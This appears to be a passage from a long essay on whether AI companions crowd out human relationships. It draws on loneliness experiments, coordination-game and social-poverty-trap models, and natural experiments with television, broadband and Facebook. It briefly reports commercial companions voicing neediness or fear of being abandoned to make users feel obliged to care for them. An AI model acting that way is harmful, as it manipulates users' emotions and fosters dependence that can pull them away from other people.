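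Human company also did better in a separate randomised experiment with 297 people, reported in *Physiologically Stressful, Socially Connecting* (Proctor, Birmingham and colleagues, 2026). Talking with a person reduced loneliness and increased connection more than talking with a chatbot, though both put some strain on the body, judging by changes in heart rate. The parity that De Freitas and colleagues found may therefore not be reliable even for single conversations.

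Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the student study, cautions that students have many chances to meet people and that a chatbot might do more for isolated older adults. In a New York pilot that Osmonbekov mentions, nearly 1,000 older adults talked with a chatbot and reported less loneliness. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how they would have felt after regular calls from a person.

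### Why minutes and weeks can give different answers

The short and long studies measured different things. A rating taken straight after a chat measures momentary mood, while the day-15 questionnaire measures a more lasting sense of lacking companionship. If every chat lowers someone's loneliness rating by 6 points but the effect wears off by morning, she can have 14 such chats and be as lonely on day 15 as she was at the start. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) similarly concludes from the wider literature that companions can relieve momentary loneliness, but that the benefits are limited and can reverse in heavy, dependent users.

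A human partner also has the least advantage over a chatbot in a single session, because an anonymous online worker has no history with you and will leave within fifteen minutes. Much of what people gain from one another, including the familiarity that Gui calls relational capital, builds up only if they meet again. By the second week, a human texting partner may know which lecturer you dread. She can also invite you to a study group, and Li's team suspects that such connections to other people are part of her advantage.

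The studies also differed in their models, their participants and how the human partners met, so time may not explain the whole gap. An experiment could measure how much of the gap is due to time by following the same people from the first 15 minutes to the end of a month, with a human partner and a chatbot under equal conditions.

### Is giving support the missing element?

Li has another explanation for the students' results. With a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back", and giving support as well as receiving it makes people feel that they matter. The message logs fit this idea. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students expressed far less towards Sam than towards one another. But we can't tell from the logs whether this affected the results. Students may have held back because Sam plainly needed nothing, and a human partner differed from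 Sam in many other ways.

Commercial companions give their users something to care for. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI system between the ages of 18 and 25. When one woman said good morning to her companion and told him she loved him, he would repeatedly ask whether she meant it. Another participant, a student, told his companion that he was tired of studying. The companion replied that she wondered whether he would stop talking to her once his life improved, and he immediately asked what was worrying her. The interviews show that some users feel obliged to look after a companion, but they can't show how common this is, because the sample is small and the researchers recruited partly among people who had posted about their experiences.

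Li's idea could therefore mean that people only need to feel they have helped, in which case a needier Sam would have worked better. It could also mean that the help has to reach someone who needs it. On that reading, a needy chatbot only imitates need, and the user's care is wasted. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) recommends that companions tell users they feel no distress when offline, so that people save their care for relationships where it meets a real need.

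De Freitas sees a danger for human relationships here. A companion might replace friends by absorbing care that the user would otherwise give to people, and not only by satisfying the user's wish for company, as researchers usually assume. For example, a woman who spends her evening reassuring a chatbot that acts anxious might have less patience for her sister's worries.

An experiment could separate the two readings. Researchers would pair each participant with a person or a chatbot and, within each group, ask half to give support and half to receive it. In *Caring for Vincent*, Lee, Ackermans and colleagues built the chatbot half of such a design, with one version of the bot looking after its users and the other needing their care. People talked to Vincent once a day for two weeks, but the bot followed a script, and Lee, Frank and IJsselsteijn describe the study's outcome measure as self-compassion,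 not loneliness.

If the feeling of helping is enough to reduce loneliness, people who support a chatbot should become less lonely than people whom a chatbot supports. If the help has to reach someone, only those who support a person should benefit. Another group could advise a chatbot that openly passed their advice on to a real student they never met. If they also became less lonely, being useful to someone would matter even without a relationship.

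De Freitas proposes a way to test whether AI companions endanger users' other relationships. If companions take up care that users would otherwise give to people, users who feel responsible for their companion, or guilty about leaving it, should withdraw more from other people than equally attached users who feel no such duty.

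## How can a more satisfying substitute leave people worse off?

An AI companion can improve every evening its users spend at home and still leave them worse off. To meet at a café, two friends have to go out on the same evening, but each decides separately whether to go. The better the evening at home, the less willing each is to risk sitting in the café alone. If both stay in, they may enjoy the evening less than if they had spent it together.

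Economists developed versions of this argument about television, overwork and social networks long before chatbots. It rests on four facts. Time is scarce, so three hours spent with Replika can't be spent with anyone else. A meeting needs at least two people, so neither can make it happen alone. When one stays away, part of the harm falls on the other, who had no say, an effect economists call an externality. Ties and social skills also weaken with disuse, so missing one evening together can make later ones worse.

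### Two friends and a better evening at home

Ruth and Ben like to meet at a café on Fridays, but they don't arrange it in advance. In this example, with invented numbers, an evening together is worth 10 points to each of them, staying in is worth 4, and going out and finding the other absent is worth 1.

If Ruth thinks Ben will come with probability p, going out is worth 10p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 9p, to her on average. That is more than the 4 she gets from a night at home if p is above 1/3. If both of them get an AI companion that raises the value of a night at home to 7, going out is worthwhile only if p is above 2/3.

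Suppose each thinks the other has an even chance of coming, which makes going out worth 5.5 on average. Before they had companions, staying in was worth 4, so both went out, met and got 10. Now staying in is worth 7, so both stay in and get 3 points less on Fridays than they did before.

Both going out and both staying in are Nash equilibria, outcomes in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice. If both go out, neither would rather be at home, because 10 is more than 7. If both stay in, neither wants to be the only one at the café. Ruth and Ben can still meet, but with the companion available, each needs much more confidence that the other will come. Friends who have met every Friday for years would have that confidence, so newer and looser ties are more at risk.

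The harm also depends on how good the companion is:

| Value of a night at home | Chance needed to go out | What Ruth and Ben do at an expected chance of 1/2 | Each friend gets | Someone with nobody to meet gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (no companion) | 33% | Go out | 10 | 4 |
| 5 | 44% | Go out | 10 | 5 |
| 6 | 56% | Stay in | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 67% | Stay in | 7 | 7 |
| 9 | 89% | Stay in | 9 | 9 |

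A companion does the most damage when it is just good enough to keep people at home. If it scores below 5.5, it doesn't harm the friends. Above 5.5 it does, but their loss shrinks as the companion improves. Above 10, both friends would rather have the companion, so on this scoring they lose nothing. Donati would reject that conclusion, because he denies that anything else can replace a relationship.

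Someone with nobody to meet gains 3 points a night. If a companion reached as many people in his position as in Ruth and Ben's, the gains and losses would cancel out.

His gain is less certain if he could have found a friend. Suppose a newcomer to a town has to spend five evenings alone in a café before he makes a friend he can meet every week. Without an AI companion, he loses 15 points over those five evenings compared with staying in, then gains 6 points each time he meets his friend instead of staying home. He is ahead after three meetings. If a companion makes each evening at home 3 points better, he loses 30 points during the search and gains only 3 per meeting, so he needs ten meetings to break even. *Self-Expansion Through AI* cites studies in which heavy, dependent use displaced human contact, especially among people who already lacked support from others. The people who benefit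 most from a companion at first may therefore also have the most to lose over time.

### What a satisfaction rating misses

Now suppose that only Ruth has a companion. She stays in on Friday and gives the evening a 7. Her solitary evenings used to be worth 4, so the companion's maker sees an improvement of 3 points. Ben goes to the café, finds nobody there and gets 1 instead of 10. After a few Fridays like this, he stays in too and gets 4.

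Compared with their old Fridays, Ruth has lost 3 points and Ben has lost 6, although he never used the app. Ruth's rating includes neither loss, because she rates the chat without comparing it to the evening she might have had, and nobody asks Ben for a rating.

The losses can also continue after the companions are gone. After some months apart, the two have less to talk about, so a meeting is worth only 8. With companions at home, each would now go out only if the other's chance of coming was above 6/7, or about 86%. If the companions then shut down, a night at home falls back to 4 for both. But if each has come to think that the other has only a one-in-four chance of turning up, going out is worth 2.75 on average. That is less than 4, so both still stay home alone.

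Groups are more fragile than pairs. A five-a-side football match needs ten players. Suppose each decides independently whether to come, and a player who comes gets 10 points if all the others do and 1 if anyone is missing. If a night at home is worth 4 points, he will come only if each of the other nine is at least 89% likely to. If it is worth 7, that threshold rises to about 96%, so a small improvement in everyone's evening at home could end the match.

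### Waiting for the other to act

Uhlaner analysed almost the same situation in her work on voting and protest. In her model, two people each choose whether to act. B is what acting is worth to someone apart from the relationship, after subtracting the costs. Ra is the relational good each gets if both act, and Rn is the one each gets if neither does. One person's payoffs are as follows:

| | The other acts | The other doesn't act |
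|---|---|---|
| Act | B + Ra | B |
| Don't act | 0 | Rn |

If B is greater than Rn, acting is better whatever the other person does. If B is lower than −Ra, not acting is always better. Between those values, each person does best by matching the other. This is an assurance game, in which people act once they feel sure enough that others will. From her table, acting is the better choice when the chance that the other person acts exceeds (Rn − B)/(Ra + Rn).

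Ruth and Ben's Fridays fit this table if we measure payoffs relative to a night at home. Going out alone is 3 points worse than staying in, so B is −3. Company adds 9, so Ra is 9, and Rn is 0. The formula gives 3/9, the same 1/3 as before. The companion lowers B to −6 because each of them now gives up more by going out, but Ra stays at 9 because the friendship is worth as much as before.

Uhlaner's Rn also covers people who bond over staying away. She mentions fundamentalist Christian groups in the United States that long encouraged members to keep out of politics. Classmates who spend Friday night with their AI companions and enjoy comparing them on Monday would have a positive Rn. If Rn were worth 3 points to Ruth and Ben, they would go out only if they had at least a 75% chance of meeting.

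Uhlaner assumes that people with a direct relationship can talk, so they can also bargain. If they disagree about what to do, one can offer the other something in return, and the person who cares more about being together is in the weaker position. When only Ruth has a companion, meeting is worth 3 points more to her than staying in, and 6 points more to Ben. So he may start to travel to her side of town and always let her choose the film. They would meet as often as before, so a time diary would show no displacement, but the friendship would be less equal.

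Gui (1996), in *On "relational goods"*, models how two people invest in the capital that builds up between them. They can invest only through coordinated actions that no contract can secure. Ben has no legal claim if Ruth loses interest, and he can't buy a guarantee that she will listen when he talks.

Gui varies his assumptions about how pairs form, whether the two people in a pair are alike, and whether each can tell what type of person the other is. The last assumption matters because investing in a new acquaintance who may soon drift away is less worthwhile, so people who can't tell who will stay may hold back from everyone. Gui also allows people's types to change, which he interprets as a change in cultural attitudes towards relationships. If AI companions made people less inclined to invest in one another, the effect could therefore spread beyond the friendships the companions first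 disrupted.

### Social poverty traps

*Economic Growth and Social Poverty* (Antoci, Sacco and Vanin, 2001) applies similar reasoning to whole societies by modeling how people divide their time between social and private activities. How much a person gets from an hour of social life depends on how much time others give to it and on the social environment built up by past meetings. For example, if others' participation has an exponent of 0.5 in the formula, a person gets 29% less from each social hour when everyone else halves the time they give.

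When social life gets worse, a person may protect herself by turning to private activities, which makes it even worse for those who remain. The economy can still grow because people work and buy more, and gross domestic product includes a subscription to a companion app but not a walk with a friend.

Antoci, Sacco and Vanin (2002), in *On the Possible Conflict Between Economic Growth and Social Development*, added a private good that can replace the relational one. Each person's well-being is

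ln C + a ln(B + bCs),

where C is basic consumption, B is the relational good, Cs is the private substitute and a is the weight of social needs. The number b measures the quality of the substitute. If b is 2, one unit of it does as much for a person as two units of the relational good.

People divide their time between work and social life. The relational good, B, is the product of a person's own social time, everyone else's social time and the stock of social capital, such as trust and clubs. If nobody else takes part, B is zero no matter how much social time one person puts in, so a society in which nobody takes part is always in equilibrium. The stock of social capital grows when people enjoy relational goods and decays at a rate δ when they don't.

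The model has at most two steady states, one with social life and one without. The one with social life exists only if, among other conditions, social capital decays slowly enough and the substitute is not too good. A society is in a social poverty trap if it is stuck in the state without social life when the other state is better. People stay out of social life because others have left it, though all would prefer to take part.

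A better substitute makes the trap easier to fall into. People take part only if social capital is above a certain level, and that level rises with b. In one of the paper's numerical examples, doubling b makes the required level about 2.4 times as high. If social capital decays at 10% and people discount the future at 3% in that example, the state with social life is the better one until b reaches about 3.25, and it remains possible until b reaches about 26. Like Ruth and Ben, the society loses its good outcome while it is still available.

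Two features of this model fit AI companions badly. The private substitute costs money but takes no time, an assumption that Antoci and colleagues call unrealistic, mentioning television as an exception. People in the model therefore give up social life to earn more. An AI companion is cheap or free and can take up whole evenings, so it competes directly with friends for time.

Impatient people also do better in the model, because patient ones work and save for later consumption. This happens because everyone treats social capital as beyond their control. In a friendship of the kind Gui describes, patience should help, because the two people who invest in the friendship also enjoy the returns.

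### When technology helps

Technology can also make social time more productive. In *The Solaria syndrome*, Antoci, Sabatini and Sodini (2012) study an economy with steady technical progress in which material goods can replace relational ones. The result depends partly on whether the two kinds of good are substitutes or complements (goods that make each other more valuable). In the 2010 working paper, the best outcomes arise when technology and social capital both support the same kind of production, either private or relational, at the expense of the other, but both kinds grow along some paths.

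*Online and offline social participation and social poverty traps* (Antoci, Sabatini and Sodini, 2014) models a more concrete version of the choice, in which people can withdraw from social life, meet others only face to face, or use social networks as well as meeting in person. The table gives the payoff from each strategy, depending on the strategy of the person encountered. The Greek letters are the paper's, and the numbers extend the example of Ruth and Ben.

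| Strategy | Encounters an isolated person | Encounters a face-to-face person | Encounters a network user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | α = 4 | α = 4 | α = 4 |
| Face to face only | β − γ = 1 | β + δ = 10 | β = 8 |
| Networks and face to face | ε − η = 5 | ε = 7 | ε + λ = 9 |

Isolated people always get the same benefit because they don't depend on anyone. The other two groups do best among people like themselves and worst among the isolated. Network users do better than face-to-face people when everyone around them has withdrawn, since they can still write to someone in another town or answer a message after a night shift.

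Each strategy then spreads or shrinks according to replicator dynamics, in which the share of people who follow it grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. Suppose 60% of people are isolated, 40% meet face to face and nobody uses networks. Those who meet face to face get 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6 on average, which is more than the 4 that isolated people get, so others copy them and their share grows. The tipping point is a share of 1/3, the same as Ruth's threshold. If a companion raises α to 7, the tipping point rises to 2/3 and the same 40% shrinks to zero.

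In the long run everyone follows the same strategy, apart from a few exact balancing points. Which strategies can win depends on two comparisons:

| | Network users do worse among face-to-face people than those people do (ε < β + δ) | Network users do at least as well (ε ≥ β + δ) |
|---|---|---|
| Being networked among the isolated pays at least as much as isolation (ε − η ≥ α) | Face to face or networked | Networked |
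| It pays less than isolation (ε − η < α) | Any of the three | Isolation or networked |

Social networks therefore remove the trap if ε − η is at least α, which means that someone surrounded by isolated people is at least as well off online as alone. With the numbers above, ε − η is 5 and α is 4, so isolation can't last once some people use networks. People may end up with 9 points each on networks when they could have had 10 face to face, but that is still more than the 4 they would get if everyone were isolated.

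An AI companion changes a different part of this model than Facebook does. Antoci and colleagues' example of isolation is playing football on a PlayStation instead of on a pitch with 21 friends. A companion likewise gives its user something to enjoy without other people, so it raises α, the payoff from isolation. When α is 7, a person among isolated people does better isolated than networked, so general isolation becomes stable again. If only 20% of people use networks and the rest are isolated, the network users get 5.8 points on average. That would have been enough to draw isolated people onto networks when isolation was worth 4, but now the network users withdraw too.

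A later model gives a less hopeful result even for social networks. In *Online Networks, Social Interaction and Segregation*, Antoci, Sabatini and Sarracino (2016) assume that sociable people get nothing from their leisure when nobody else is available, so general isolation is always stable, whatever networks offer. The results differ because people in the 2014 model could rely on a worldwide online community when others in their own town had withdrawn.

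The 2016 model also includes friction between network users and everyone else. At a dinner where half the guests keep checking their phones, the other half may feel ignored, while the phone users feel uneasy if they have to put their phones away. The less the two groups enjoy each other's company, the more easily both become isolated. Severe enough friction can isolate both groups even when almost everyone is sociable at the start.

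### Don't people choose what they prefer?

Ruth chose the companion freely, and many economists would infer that she prefers it. They would be relying on revealed preference, the idea that people's choices are the best evidence of what they want. The idea fits the newcomer who has nobody to meet and talks to a chatbot, since it would take a strong argument to show that he chose the wrong way to spend his evening.

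We can infer less from Ruth's choice. She preferred a guaranteed 7 to an even chance of 10 or 1, but a guaranteed evening with Ben was never an option. If they could have chosen together, both would have picked the café. We can infer even less from Ben's choice, since he stayed in only because Ruth had stopped coming.

In 1976 the economist Fred Hirsch described what he called defensive consumption. When the air gets dirtier or the roads more crowded, people spend money to protect themselves, although their tastes haven't changed. *The ecology of social interactions in online and offline environments* (Antoci, Delfino and colleagues, 2016) applies the idea to social life. Someone who watches films alone on a home cinema system doesn't suffer when the local cinema closes or her friends are busy. In the paper's model, people can also respond to rudeness on social networks by being rude themselves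 or by withdrawing. Each of these choices makes sense individually, but as they spread, social life becomes less rewarding for everyone.

A companion is an especially safe choice because it is always available. People who dislike risk would need odds even better than 2/3 to choose the café instead.

The objection is more convincing for close friends. Ruth can text Ben "Are you coming?", and if he says yes, she expects 10 points and will go. If two people can easily arrange to meet but still stay at home with their AI companions, they probably prefer staying in, at least that evening. The trap is more plausible where one message can't settle who will come, as in a choir, a youth club or a pub where people drop in. It is also plausible for acquaintances who would have become friends but don't yet know each other well enough to text.

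Choices can also mislead when people want something more than they like it, a distinction that Kirk and colleagues apply to AI companions. Someone may open the app because of a strong urge and enjoy it less than she would have enjoyed a phone call. The economic models leave this out, because people in them always move towards whatever is more rewarding. According to the 2016 segregation model, social networks that are less rewarding than meeting in person should eventually lose all their users. Facebook still has billions of users, so either people find it rewarding enough or they don't always choose the more rewarding option.

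### Could a companion bring people together?

A companion could also complement human company. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* suggests that well-designed ones might help users work through problems in their relationships and approach other people with more emotional maturity. They could also take over some of the tiring work of emotional support, so that human carers can save their energy for when it matters most. There is some evidence of a similar effect from earlier technology. Sabatini and Sarracino (2014), in *E-participation*, found that using social networks increased face-to-face contact, though it lowered trust in other people.

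The example of Ruth and Ben shows how large such a benefit would have to be. Suppose a companion raises the value of a night at home to 7 points but also helps both of them be better company. With an even chance of meeting, they would go out only if an evening together were worth more than 13 points. That would be a gain of more than 3 points, which is a lot to expect from conversation practice.

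It would be much easier for the companion to change what Ruth and Ben expect of each other. If it suggested that Ruth text Ben, and his reply raised her estimate of the chance that he would go out from 50% to 90%, she would go out too, even if an evening at home were worth 7 points. A shy man who rehearses an invitation with a companion and then sends it may gain in the same way. So the same product could be a complement to human company or a substitute for it, depending on whether its users contact anyone.

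A companion is less likely to complement human contact if its appeal keeps growing while the practice it offers stops helping. A user who rehearses conversations with it for a month may gain confidence, but in the second year she may only be enjoying the chats. A one-month study could therefore find that the companion complements human contact when a longer study would find that it replaces some of that contact.

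### Do the models assume what they predict?

These models largely assume their results. In the 2002 model, Antoci, Sacco and Vanin assume a perfect substitute for the relational good, for simplicity. In the 2014 model, Antoci and colleagues say they chose their assumptions to focus on cases where isolation would be a trap without social networks. Someone who doubts that a chatbot can replace an evening with a friend will find no evidence either way in a model that assumes the replacement.

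These models also leave out much of what makes something a relational good. The 2001 model starts from the idea that it matters who the other participants are, but then drops this for simplicity. A person in these models can meet anyone. As a result, they overstate Ben's loss when Ruth stops coming, because he could find other company, but they also understate it, because the new person wouldn't be Ruth.

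The models are still useful for working out what happens if substitution does occur. In them, a mediocre companion can do more harm than an excellent one, people who never use a companion can lose more than those who do, and removing the companions may not bring the meetings back.

Researchers can test whether AI use substitutes for time with other people. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports the result in its title, as one would expect if AI use had been replacing human contact. The result also suggests that people who have withdrawn from others can often reconnect, at least while there are still people to meet.

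To test for the externality, researchers would also have to follow the users' friends. They could recruit several hundred pairs of friends, give an AI companion to one randomly chosen member of each pair, and measure how often each friend sees other people. If the models are right, the friends without a companion should also see people less often, and the drop should be larger in pairs that had no fixed arrangement to meet.

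## Did television, the internet and social media crowd out time together?

Television, broadband and social media each made an evening at home more attractive, so their history is a rough test of these models, with mixed results. Indonesians with better television reception took less part in clubs and associations, as did Britons with faster internet. Faster internet did not measurably reduce how often Britons met their friends, but Americans who left Facebook for a month spent more time with friends and family.

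The political scientist Robert Putnam prompted much of this research with *Bowling Alone* (2000), in which he documented a decline in American civic life since the 1960s and blamed television for part of it. Olken (2009) points out in *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* that the only study Putnam had to support a causal link was about the arrival of television in three isolated Canadian communities.

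### Watching alone

*Watching Alone* (Bruni and Stanca, 2008) proposes a "relational treadmill" to explain why people in growing economies don't seem to become happier as their incomes rise. It argues that people consume fewer relational goods, which offsets the benefit of a higher income, and that television is a major reason.

Bruni and Stanca used the World Values Survey, in which people around the world rate their satisfaction with life from 1 to 10. The sample was 259,947 adults in 80 countries between 1990 and 2004, according to the World Database of Happiness entry *Bruni & Stanca (2006)*. People who socialised and volunteered more were more satisfied, and people who watched more television did less of both.

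In both patterns, cause and effect could run the other way. A man may watch television every night because he has no friends to see, and cheerful people may get more invitations. Bruni and Stanca therefore used instrumental variables, and the results held. An instrument shifts the suspected cause but can affect the outcome only through that cause. Researchers use only the part of the cause that the instrument predicts. According to Createquity's *Watching Alone* (2016), a summary of the debate, the instrument for social activity was how important people considered friends and family, and the instrument for viewing was how important they considered television.

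These instruments are not convincing, however. Someone with nobody to see may well call television important for that reason, so the method doesn't rule out the possibility that isolation leads people to watch more. The study shows that heavy viewers in many countries have less social life, but it doesn't establish that television is the cause.

Kataria and Regner (2011), in *A note on the relationship between television viewing and individual happiness*, raised a different objection, that Bruni and Stanca's model of life satisfaction left out the direct effect of watching television. Suppose an extra hour of television a day lowers a viewer's life satisfaction by 0.10 points through lost company but raises it by 0.15 points through enjoyment. A model that includes only the lost company will show harm, although she is better off. When Kataria and Regner added viewing itself to the model,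 they found little support for the claim that television generally makes people less happy. Results varied widely between countries, and Createquity reports that even where the effect was negative, it was very small compared with the effects of income and health.

Their objection weakens the claim about happiness but not the claim about displacement, because television could make viewers happier and still reduce the time they spend with friends.

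In *A Note on Income Aspirations, Television and Happiness*, Schneider criticised an earlier paper in which Bruni and Stanca argued that television makes people less happy by raising their material aspirations. According to Createquity, Schneider found that they had put some countries in the wrong group, and that the effect of viewing was no longer significant after he corrected this.

### Two accidents of television reception

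Later researchers looked for natural experiments, in which one group gets more television than another for reasons unrelated to their social lives. In rural Java, for example, mountains block television signals in some villages but not in others nearby.

Olken surveyed more than 600 villages there in 2003 and 2004. A typical village had 179 social groups, about one for every 15 adults, including religious study groups, neighbourhood associations and savings clubs. The average adult went to about one meeting a week. For each extra television channel a village could receive, people watched about seven more minutes of television a day. They also listened to about seven more minutes of radio, probably because places with good television signals also had good radio signals.

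Each extra channel was associated with about 7% fewer social groups, or 12 or 13 fewer in a typical village. Adults also took part in about 4% fewer types of social activity over three months. Savings groups, school committees, neighbourhood associations and community self-help projects shrank most. Informal gatherings did not make up for the loss, and people in villages with better reception trusted others less.

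Villages with good reception might have differed in other ways, so Olken also followed places across Indonesia over time. Outside the capital, Indonesians could watch only one state channel until private stations began broadcasting in 1993. With each channel a subdistrict gained, the chance that a resident took part in any social organisation over three months fell by 2.4 percentage points. Because the two methods gave consistent results, Olken's study is the strongest evidence that television crowded out time together.

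All the villages were building a road, so Olken could also check whether public projects suffered. In villages with good reception, fewer people came to the planning meetings, but just as many spoke, and officials stole no more of the money. Judging the meetings only by the road would have missed that neighbours spent less time together.

Chadi and Hoffmann's *Television, health, and happiness* (2026) is much more favourable to television. They studied West Germany in the late 1980s, when commercial television was new and few homes had cable. A handful of old transmitters happened to have a powerful frequency free. Once the authorities gave those frequencies to commercial channels, households within range could watch action series such as *Knight Rider*, while households further away could not.

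Chadi and Hoffmann followed the same people from 1987 to 1989 in a national survey. Those within range of the strongest transmitter watched about 1.6 more hours of television a week. Their life satisfaction rose by 0.29 points on a scale from 0 to 10 compared with people out of range, and their health did not suffer. Their time on housework fell by about as much as their viewing rose.

Heavy viewers in the same survey were less satisfied with life than light viewers. But when Chadi and Hoffmann compared each person's answers across years, watching more television was no longer associated with lower satisfaction. This suggests that unhappy people watch more television, rather than that television makes them unhappy.

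The German result is hard to reconcile with a social trap. If television had kept everyone in a region at home and left them all worse off, average satisfaction there should have fallen. Chadi and Hoffmann compared whole regions, so their average includes people whose friends stayed in to watch, and it would reflect much of the harm to others that a viewer's own rating misses.

But the survey didn't ask about time with friends, only about child care, work, training, repairs, hobbies, housework and television. West Germans may have met less often even if they enjoyed their evenings more. The gain is also surprisingly large for 14 extra minutes of television a day. Chadi and Hoffmann suspect that people underreported their extra viewing because many Germans looked down on television. If so, the gain per hour was smaller than it seems. West Germans already watched about 20 hours a week before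 the new channels arrived, so the result is about the effect of slightly more television, not its introduction.

### Why broadband studies disagree

The internet could have reduced time together more than television because it offers more to do at home, or less because people can use it to arrange to meet. Economists tested this in Germany and Britain using two unplanned effects of how telephone networks were built.

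After reunification, the German state telephone company gave 11% of East German households fibre lines. These lines were incompatible with DSL, the technology that later brought broadband to most of Germany over copper wires, so these households had slow internet for years. In *Surfing Alone?*, Bauernschuster, Falck and Woessmann compared how social life changed in these households and in other East German households.

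In *Broadband Internet and social capital*, Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues (2022) combined a map of Britain's telephone exchanges with surveys that followed the same people for many years. Nearly everyone had copper wires, but a broadband signal fades as it travels along them, so households close to their exchange got faster connections than those several kilometres away. Engineers had laid out the network in the 1930s, when distance didn't affect the quality of a call.

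| | East Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| What slowed some people's internet | Fibre lines that could not carry DSL | A long copper wire to the exchange |
| People in the main analysis | Just over 3,000 | About 20,000 |
| Comparison over time | 2001 with 2008 | Before 2005 with 2005–2017 |
| Clubs, parties and volunteering | No significant change | 4.7% fewer took part for each 1.8 km closer to the exchange |
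| Meeting friends | No significant change | No significant change up to 2008 |

In Britain, participation fell most in political parties, by 19% for each 1.8 km, compared with about 10% in voluntary service groups and 4% in trade unions. Professional associations did not lose a significant number of members, perhaps because people deal with them during working hours. Geraci and colleagues estimate that faster internet made about 450,000 people less likely to take part in an organisation.

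By contrast, East Germans with access to broadband seemed to become more sociable. Bauernschuster and colleagues combined visits to theatres, concerts and bars, contact with friends and relatives, volunteering, political activity and interest in politics into one index. They estimated that home broadband raised this index by 1.3 standard deviations. That would move someone from the middle of the population to above about 90% of it, which is too large an effect to be believable.

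The estimate is so large because the fibre lines made only a modest difference to who had broadband. People in the affected areas were 8 percentage points less likely to have it, and their index was 0.11 SD lower. The estimated effect of broadband itself is the second figure divided by the first, so a small error in either becomes a big error in the result. Of the separate measures, only interest in politics rose significantly.

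A comparison of about 12,000 people across Germany, before and after some of them got broadband, found a more plausible gain of roughly 0.05 SD. The estimated effect was negative only for socialising with friends and relatives, and it was not statistically significant. The study is good evidence against a large decline in social life, but it doesn't show convincingly that social life improved. Deutsche Telekom, which sells broadband, partly funded the study.

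In the British study, living 1.8 km closer to the exchange raised the share of people who reported broadband at home by only about 0.9 percentage points, but lowered the share who took part in organisations by about 1.3 points. Even if everyone who gained broadband this way had stopped taking part, participation would have fallen by at most about 0.9 points. Some of the drop must therefore come from people who would have had broadband anyway but got a faster connection, unless the survey answers understate the difference in access. Geraci and colleagues consider those answers unreliable because many people didn't know whether their connection counted as broadband.

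Geraci and colleagues attribute the contrast between the countries to what people did online. In 2005, British users were more likely to shop, play games and look for other entertainment, while Germans were more likely to keep in touch with others, follow public affairs and learn. Germans were also already more active in politics and voluntary work, so they had more use for a tool that helps organise both. This explanation is plausible, but the two countries differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove it. The timing of the studies is a less likely explanation, because the British decline had already appeared between 2005 and 2008, while the German study was under way.

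The two studies' findings are closer on friends than on clubs. An earlier version of the British study, *Broadband Internet and Social Capital* (Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues, 2018), reported a decline in some forms of offline interaction, but the final version found no significant change in how often people met friends or talked to neighbours. The estimate is fairly precise, and suggests that 1.8 km less wire lowered the share of people who met friends at least once or twice a week by at most about one percentage point.

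But that measure, like the Lubben scale, would miss some displacement, such as a drop from four evenings a week with friends to one. The British survey also stopped asking the question after 2008, before most people had smartphones or spent much time on social media.

The difference between clubs and friends fits the earlier argument that a trap is less likely where people can settle who will come with one message. Broadband may also have replaced some evenings with friends and made others easier to arrange, so that the two effects cancelled out.

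### What people do when they leave Facebook

Researchers can run experiments on social media use by paying people to stop. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, did this with US Facebook users in the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. They asked 2,844 users how much money they would want to deactivate their accounts, then paid a randomly chosen group to do so and checked that they stayed off. Stanford Magazine reports that all the participants had used Facebook for at least 15 minutes a day.

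Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day for the average person. People spent less time online overall instead of moving to Instagram or Twitter, and they spent more time watching television alone and socialising with friends and family. They also knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and felt slightly better, by about 0.09 standard deviations.

So Facebook was displacing television as well as some time with other people, and it is hard to say how much of the improvement in mood came from being with people. Chadi and Hoffmann even suggest that social media may lower well-being partly by taking time away from television, which appears beneficial in their own results.

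The experiment probably doesn't measure Facebook's full effect on social life, because each participant left while nearly all their friends stayed. A participant with a free evening could call a friend who was still busy scrolling. If they had all left together, they would have had more free evenings in common but lost a convenient way to organise parties. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

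Allcott and colleagues also found that people used Facebook much less after the four weeks and asked for less money to give it up again. Apparently, they had first asked for more than Facebook was worth to them. People who have never gone without a product may choose it partly out of habit, which complicates the argument from revealed preference.

In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues reported a much larger experiment, run before the 2020 election. They compared people who left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks with people who left for only the first week. Leaving for the full six weeks improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 SD for Facebook and 0.04 SD for Instagram. These effects are very small, and we can't tell from mood alone whether people saw more of their friends.

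In their 2022 review, *Social Media Use, Social Displacement, and Well-Being*, Jeffrey Hall and Dong Liu doubt that social media displaces much time with other people. People often check their phones when they couldn't have met anyone, such as on a bus or in a queue, and an hour on Instagram may replace an hour of television. Sociable people also have more friends to follow online. Geraci and colleagues cite studies of college students in 2006 and 2007 in which heavier Facebook users also had more offline contact with friends and family.

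In the 2018 experiment, people socialised more after they left Facebook, which counts against the strongest version of this doubt. But they also spent part of the freed time watching television alone, which supports a weaker version. An hour on social media therefore displaces less than an hour of company, perhaps much less. Counting all screen time as time lost with friends would greatly exaggerate displacement.

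### Products that users wish did not exist

People may keep using a product only because everyone else does. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023) by asking US college students how much someone would have to pay them to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, with real money at stake. If other students stayed, the average student wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. By the usual economic measure, both products made users better off.

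The researchers then found that students would pay, on average, $28 to have everyone, including themselves, leave TikTok and $10 to have everyone leave Instagram. After accounting for how unpleasant it is to be a non-user among users, the researchers estimated that 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users would be better off if the product did not exist.

A student can give both prices honestly. If only she leaves TikTok, she misses the jokes and plans that her classmates share there, so she wants compensation. If they all leave, there is nothing there to miss, and she gets back the time she used to spend on the app. Ruth and Ben are in much the same position.

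The study shows that people's willingness to use a product, or even to pay for it, is weak evidence that they are glad it exists. It doesn't show that students would otherwise have spent the time together. They might dislike TikTok because it distracts them from work or makes them feel inadequate.

### What carries over to AI companions

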